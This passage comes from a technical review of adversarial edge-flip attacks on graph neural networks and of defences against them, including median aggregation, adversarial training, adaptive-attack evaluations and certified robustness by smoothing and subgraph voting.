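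Zhu and colleagues chose the edits to attack a simplified GCN, then reused them on every model. The table therefore shows how well each model withstands an attack designed for a different one.

### Averages that ignore outliers

Another approach replaces the mean of the neighbours' values with a median. If four neighbours have the value 1 and an attacker adds one with the value −10, the mean falls to −1.2 but the median stays at 1. Soft Median uses a smooth approximation of the median so that gradient-based training still works. The protection fails once the attacker's edges outnumber the genuine ones, which takes only two additions at a node with a single neighbour.

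Results for this approach depend on the attack. A GCN with the closely related Soft Medoid kept 40.00% accuracy in the Nettack test on Cora, about twice the plain GCN's score. When Metattack changed 20% of the edges before training, the Soft Medoid GCN scored 29.66%, slightly below the plain GCN's 31.98%.

### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training attacks the current model at every training step and updates the model on the edited graph. This prepares the model for edits made after training, but does not guarantee protection if the training graph is already poisoned.

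Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, found that earlier tests of this method were misleading. The test nodes and their clean edges were already in the training graph, so a model could become perfectly robust by memorising that graph and ignoring later changes. Earlier studies also trained on a first model's predictions for the unlabelled nodes, which included the test nodes, and most of the reported robustness came from this step. Gosch and colleagues therefore kept the test nodes out of the graph until training had finished.

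They also limited the edits at each node to half its degree. Without this limit, a GPR-GNN trained on a small social network learned to nearly ignore the edges. Their attack with the limit is called LR-BCD, and PR-BCD is the same kind of attack without it. The table shows accuracy on CiteSeer, where adversarial training used LR-BCD.

| Model | Training | Clean | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
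| GCN | ordinary | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN | adversarial | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| Soft Median | ordinary | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GPR-GNN | ordinary | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPR-GNN | adversarial | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |

GPR-GNN did badly in the Nettack test but does best here. Its output is

softmax(γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + … + γ_K·Â^K·H),

where H comes from each node's own features and training sets the weights γ. That freedom seems to help mainly when training includes attacked graphs. A GCN has no such weights to adjust and gains less.

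The 25% budget is a share of the edges belonging to the test nodes, which make up a tenth of the graph, so it comes to only roughly 2.5% of all edges. But the attacks optimised directly against each model, including its defence, so these results are stronger evidence than those in the Nettack table.

### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues argued for such tests in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* They sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven before running any experiments: the Jaccard filter, SVD, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard, Soft Median, RGCN and GRAND. RGCN represents each node by a probability distribution and gives uncertain features less weight. GRAND trains on randomly altered copies of the data and rewards consistent predictions.

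Each defence needed its own attack. The Jaccard filter took about half an hour to break, and SVD took about three days. Ordinary attacks on SVD waste flips on edges that the decomposition filters out, and gradients through the decomposition are unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore approximated its output as

SVD(A + changes) ≈ SVD(A) + changes × weights,

where a pair of nodes gets a high weight if an edge between them fits the main components of the clean graph. The attack could then find edges that would survive the filter, often ones leading to high-degree nodes. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges brought accuracy below 24%. The best graph models in the Nettack table all use SVD, so their scores could fall a long way under an attack like this one.

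Attacking Pro-GNN required combining several techniques. Edits found against one trained copy often failed against a copy trained from another random start, so the attack alternated between several copies. It also dropped the slow low-rank term during the search and started from edits that already worked against a GCN.

Adaptive attacks reduced the measured robustness of the seven defences by 40% on average compared with non-adaptive attacks. The 40% is a relative fall in the robustness measure, not a fall of 40 points in accuracy. For attacks on the whole graph, this measure is the area between the curve of the model's accuracy against the attack budget and the accuracy of a neural network that uses no edges. The area is counted only up to the budget where the two meet, because beyond it the operator would do better to discard the graph.

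Almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN tuned with the same care. GRAND and Soft Median kept some advantage in some settings. The experiments mainly used Cora-ML and CiteSeer, and the ranking of the defences differed between the two.

### How to build an adaptive attack

The steps that Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend translate into a procedure for a tester:

1. Work out which edits the defence would let through, and search among those.
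2. Try cheap attacks first, such as edits that broke another model, or a search that tries every single flip at a target and keeps the best.
3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model itself. For poisoning, follow the gradient through the training process.
4. If a component blocks or distorts the gradient, approximate it or switch it off during the search. Restore the complete defence before measuring accuracy.
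5. Use a loss that does not spend flips on nodes the model already gets wrong.
6. Tune the attack's settings, restart it several times, and report the strongest result at each budget.

The search should include edge deletions, which were unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft Median. The tester should also tune the defence, since several defences did poorly with their published settings and a bad setting can make a good method look ineffective.

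Mujkanovic and colleagues published their edited graphs as a first test for new defences. A model that fails on any of them is not robust, but one that passes may still be weak. For example, the SVD defence would have passed part of the test if it had not included graphs edited specifically to attack SVD.

An attack that skips step 4 can be called adaptive without really adapting to the defence. In their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly against defended models and found only marginal differences from the version that used a fixed surrogate. They deliberately left out attacks built around each defence's mechanism, so their result is weak evidence of how the defences would perform against such attacks.

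### Newer attacks and newer defences

*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) searches for attacks without using gradients. It starts with many random sets of edge flips and measures the model's accuracy under each. It keeps the sets that lower accuracy most, combines parts of them, makes random changes and repeats. It can attack any defence whose predictions it can query, and it measures the joint effect of several flips, which gradients don't capture.

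On average, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. In targeted tests on Cora-ML with up to ten flips, EvA failed on two nodes and PR-BCD failed on 16, though PR-BCD did better with just one flip. With a budget of about 5%, EvA pushed the accuracy of many models, including some defended ones, below that of a neural network that doesn't use edges. Soft Median fell that far only with a budget of at least 20%. EvA needs a very large number of queries and covers only edits made after training.

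Most defences from the last two years have had weaker tests. In *TopFeaRe*, Fan, Chen and colleagues propose a graph-cleaning method that scores node pairs by shared neighbours within two steps and by feature similarity. After Metattack changed 25% of Cora-ML's edges, a GCN on the cleaned graph reached 79.2%, compared with 62.8% for SVD. But the evaluation uses four existing attacks, none designed against TopFeaRe. One of the four, Nettack, is a poor test because five flips lowered even the undefended GCN only from 83.4% to 83.0%. A simple adaptive attack would add only edges with a high combined similarity score.

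*GPromptShield* (2026) explains that such defences fail because most rely on one property to tell added edges from genuine ones, and an attacker can choose edits that preserve that property. It describes training a detector on generated adversarial edges instead. Such a detector could still miss edits unlike those it was trained on.

*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies adversarial training to a practical task, using a GraphSAGE variant that detects attacks in network traffic. Training with mild edits improved detection even when the edits at test time were much heavier. The tests appear to vary the number of flows or computers the attacker adds, but not to search for the additions that would most harm the adversarially trained model.

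### Defences for embeddings trained without labels

There is very little evidence on how to defend DeepWalk, node2vec and contrastive embeddings. All seven defences in the adaptive study protect graph neural networks trained on labels, and the tests by Gosch and colleagues and those with EvA also use such networks. None of this work shows that a DeepWalk pipeline can withstand an attacker who knows its defence.

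Adversarial training makes a model's weights robust so that they can be reused after the graph changes. It does not transfer easily to DeepWalk, which has no such weights. Contrastive learning is a closer fit because it already trains on altered copies of the graph, and some of the random alterations could be replaced with adversarial ones. It is an open question whether this would protect a chosen attribute against an adaptive attack.

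The principle behind separate aggregation is easier to apply. An operator with trustworthy node features can give them to the classifier alongside the DeepWalk vector, so that part of its input does not depend on edges. For testing, a search like EvA's would also work on DeepWalk, but it would require retraining the embedding for every candidate set of edge flips, which is feasible on a graph the size of Cora but not on a large social network.

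### Certificates from random copies of the graph

A certificate proves that no set of edits up to a stated size can change a prediction, which testing can't do because a better attack might succeed where others failed.

Randomized smoothing certifies a prediction by voting over noisy copies of the graph. Gosch and colleagues delete each existing edge with probability 0.6 and add each missing edge with probability 0.01. They classify a node in 100,000 such copies and take the majority class. An attacker's edit is one more change among many random ones, which limits how far it can shift the vote.

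An edge added by the attacker appears in 1% of the copies of the clean graph and 40% of the copies of the edited one. If 82.5% of the clean votes are correct, then in the worst case the 17.5% that are wrong include every copy with the edge and a sixth of those without it. After the edit, the error rate would be 40% plus a sixth of the remaining 60%, which is 50%. The correct class therefore needs more than 82.5% of the clean votes to be sure of keeping its majority after one addition. The same calculation gives 99.0% for three additions and 95.9% for five deletions, before allowing for sampling error.

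On CiteSeer, the adversarially trained GPR-GNN has a certified accuracy of 69.1% at three edge additions, compared with 1.7% for an ordinary GCN. For 69.1% of test nodes, the smoothed GPR-GNN predicts the right class and adding any three edges cannot change that prediction, at a significance level of 5%. The guarantee does not cover a fourth addition, or three additions combined with a deletion.

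The noise explains much of that gap. In a version of CiteSeer with 2,110 nodes, the average node keeps only 1.4 of its 3.5 neighbours in each noisy copy and gains about 21 random ones. A model can do well under those conditions only by relying heavily on node features.

Zhu and colleagues used milder noise and averaged the certified radius over correctly classified nodes. On Cora, the average was 0.06 additions or 1.75 deletions for a GCN, and 1.86 additions or 8.52 deletions for APPNP. The GCN's low figure for additions is worrying because attackers mostly add edges.

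An attacker can also target the certificates. Akhondzadeh and colleagues had EvA minimise the number of certified nodes instead of accuracy. With a 5% budget, certified accuracy fell below that of a neural network that uses no edges. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so an operator who checks only accuracy on held-out nodes would not notice the attack.

### Certificates from votes over parts of the graph

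*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents PGNNCert, which certifies a model against edits made before training. It uses a hash function to assign each edge to one of S subgraphs and trains a separate classifier on each subgraph, so adding or removing an edge can change at most one classifier. The classifiers then vote on the final prediction.

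Suppose 38 of 50 classifiers vote for class A and 7 for class B. Each changed classifier can move one vote from A to B, which narrows the lead of 31 by two. After 15 flips A still leads by 23 to 22, but a sixteenth could reverse the result, so the certified number is 15. Even a unanimous vote gives at most 25, which is why Li and colleagues report certificates of up to 25 edges with 50 subgraphs. Unlike smoothing, this guarantee involves no sampling error.

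A second version puts all outgoing edges of a node into the same subgraph, which protects better against attackers who add whole nodes. But an edge flip can then affect two classifiers, so a certified size of 25 covers only 12 flips. On Cora-ML with 60 subgraphs, 58.8% of test nodes had correct predictions certified at that size. Forty Metattack edits lowered actual accuracy only from 67.5% to 66.1%, but Metattack was not designed to attack the vote.

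The method loses little accuracy, scoring 68% on Cora-ML and 67% on CiteSeer, compared with 73% and 66% for an ordinary GCN. However, it requires training S models, and splitting the edges leaves each classifier with very few. On Cora-ML, the average node has 5.7 neighbours in the full graph but about 0.1 in each of 50 subgraphs, so the classifiers must rely almost entirely on features. The fair comparison is therefore with a neural network that is trained on the same labels but ignores edges, since edge flips cannot affect its predictions.

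The voting argument would also hold for DeepWalk if training were deterministic, with fixed random seeds. But most nodes in each subgraph would have no edges, and DeepWalk has no node features to use instead.

### Certified edits and attack budgets

Certificates cover a useful range of targeted attacks. Nettack tests often allow one to five flips per target, and a node with a vote lead of 12 is safe from five. Bojchevski and Günnemann set the limit at d + 3, where d is the node's number of neighbours. This allows six flips at a node with three neighbours, and a vote lead of 13 is enough to protect it.

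Attacks on the whole graph flip far more edges than that. The maximum of 25 flips is 0.3% of Cora-ML's 7,981 edges, while a 5% budget is 399 flips, and Gupta and Chakraborty allowed VIKING 1,000. Certifying 399 flips by voting would take at least 798 subgraphs with about ten edges each, so the operator would be making almost no use of the graph's structure.
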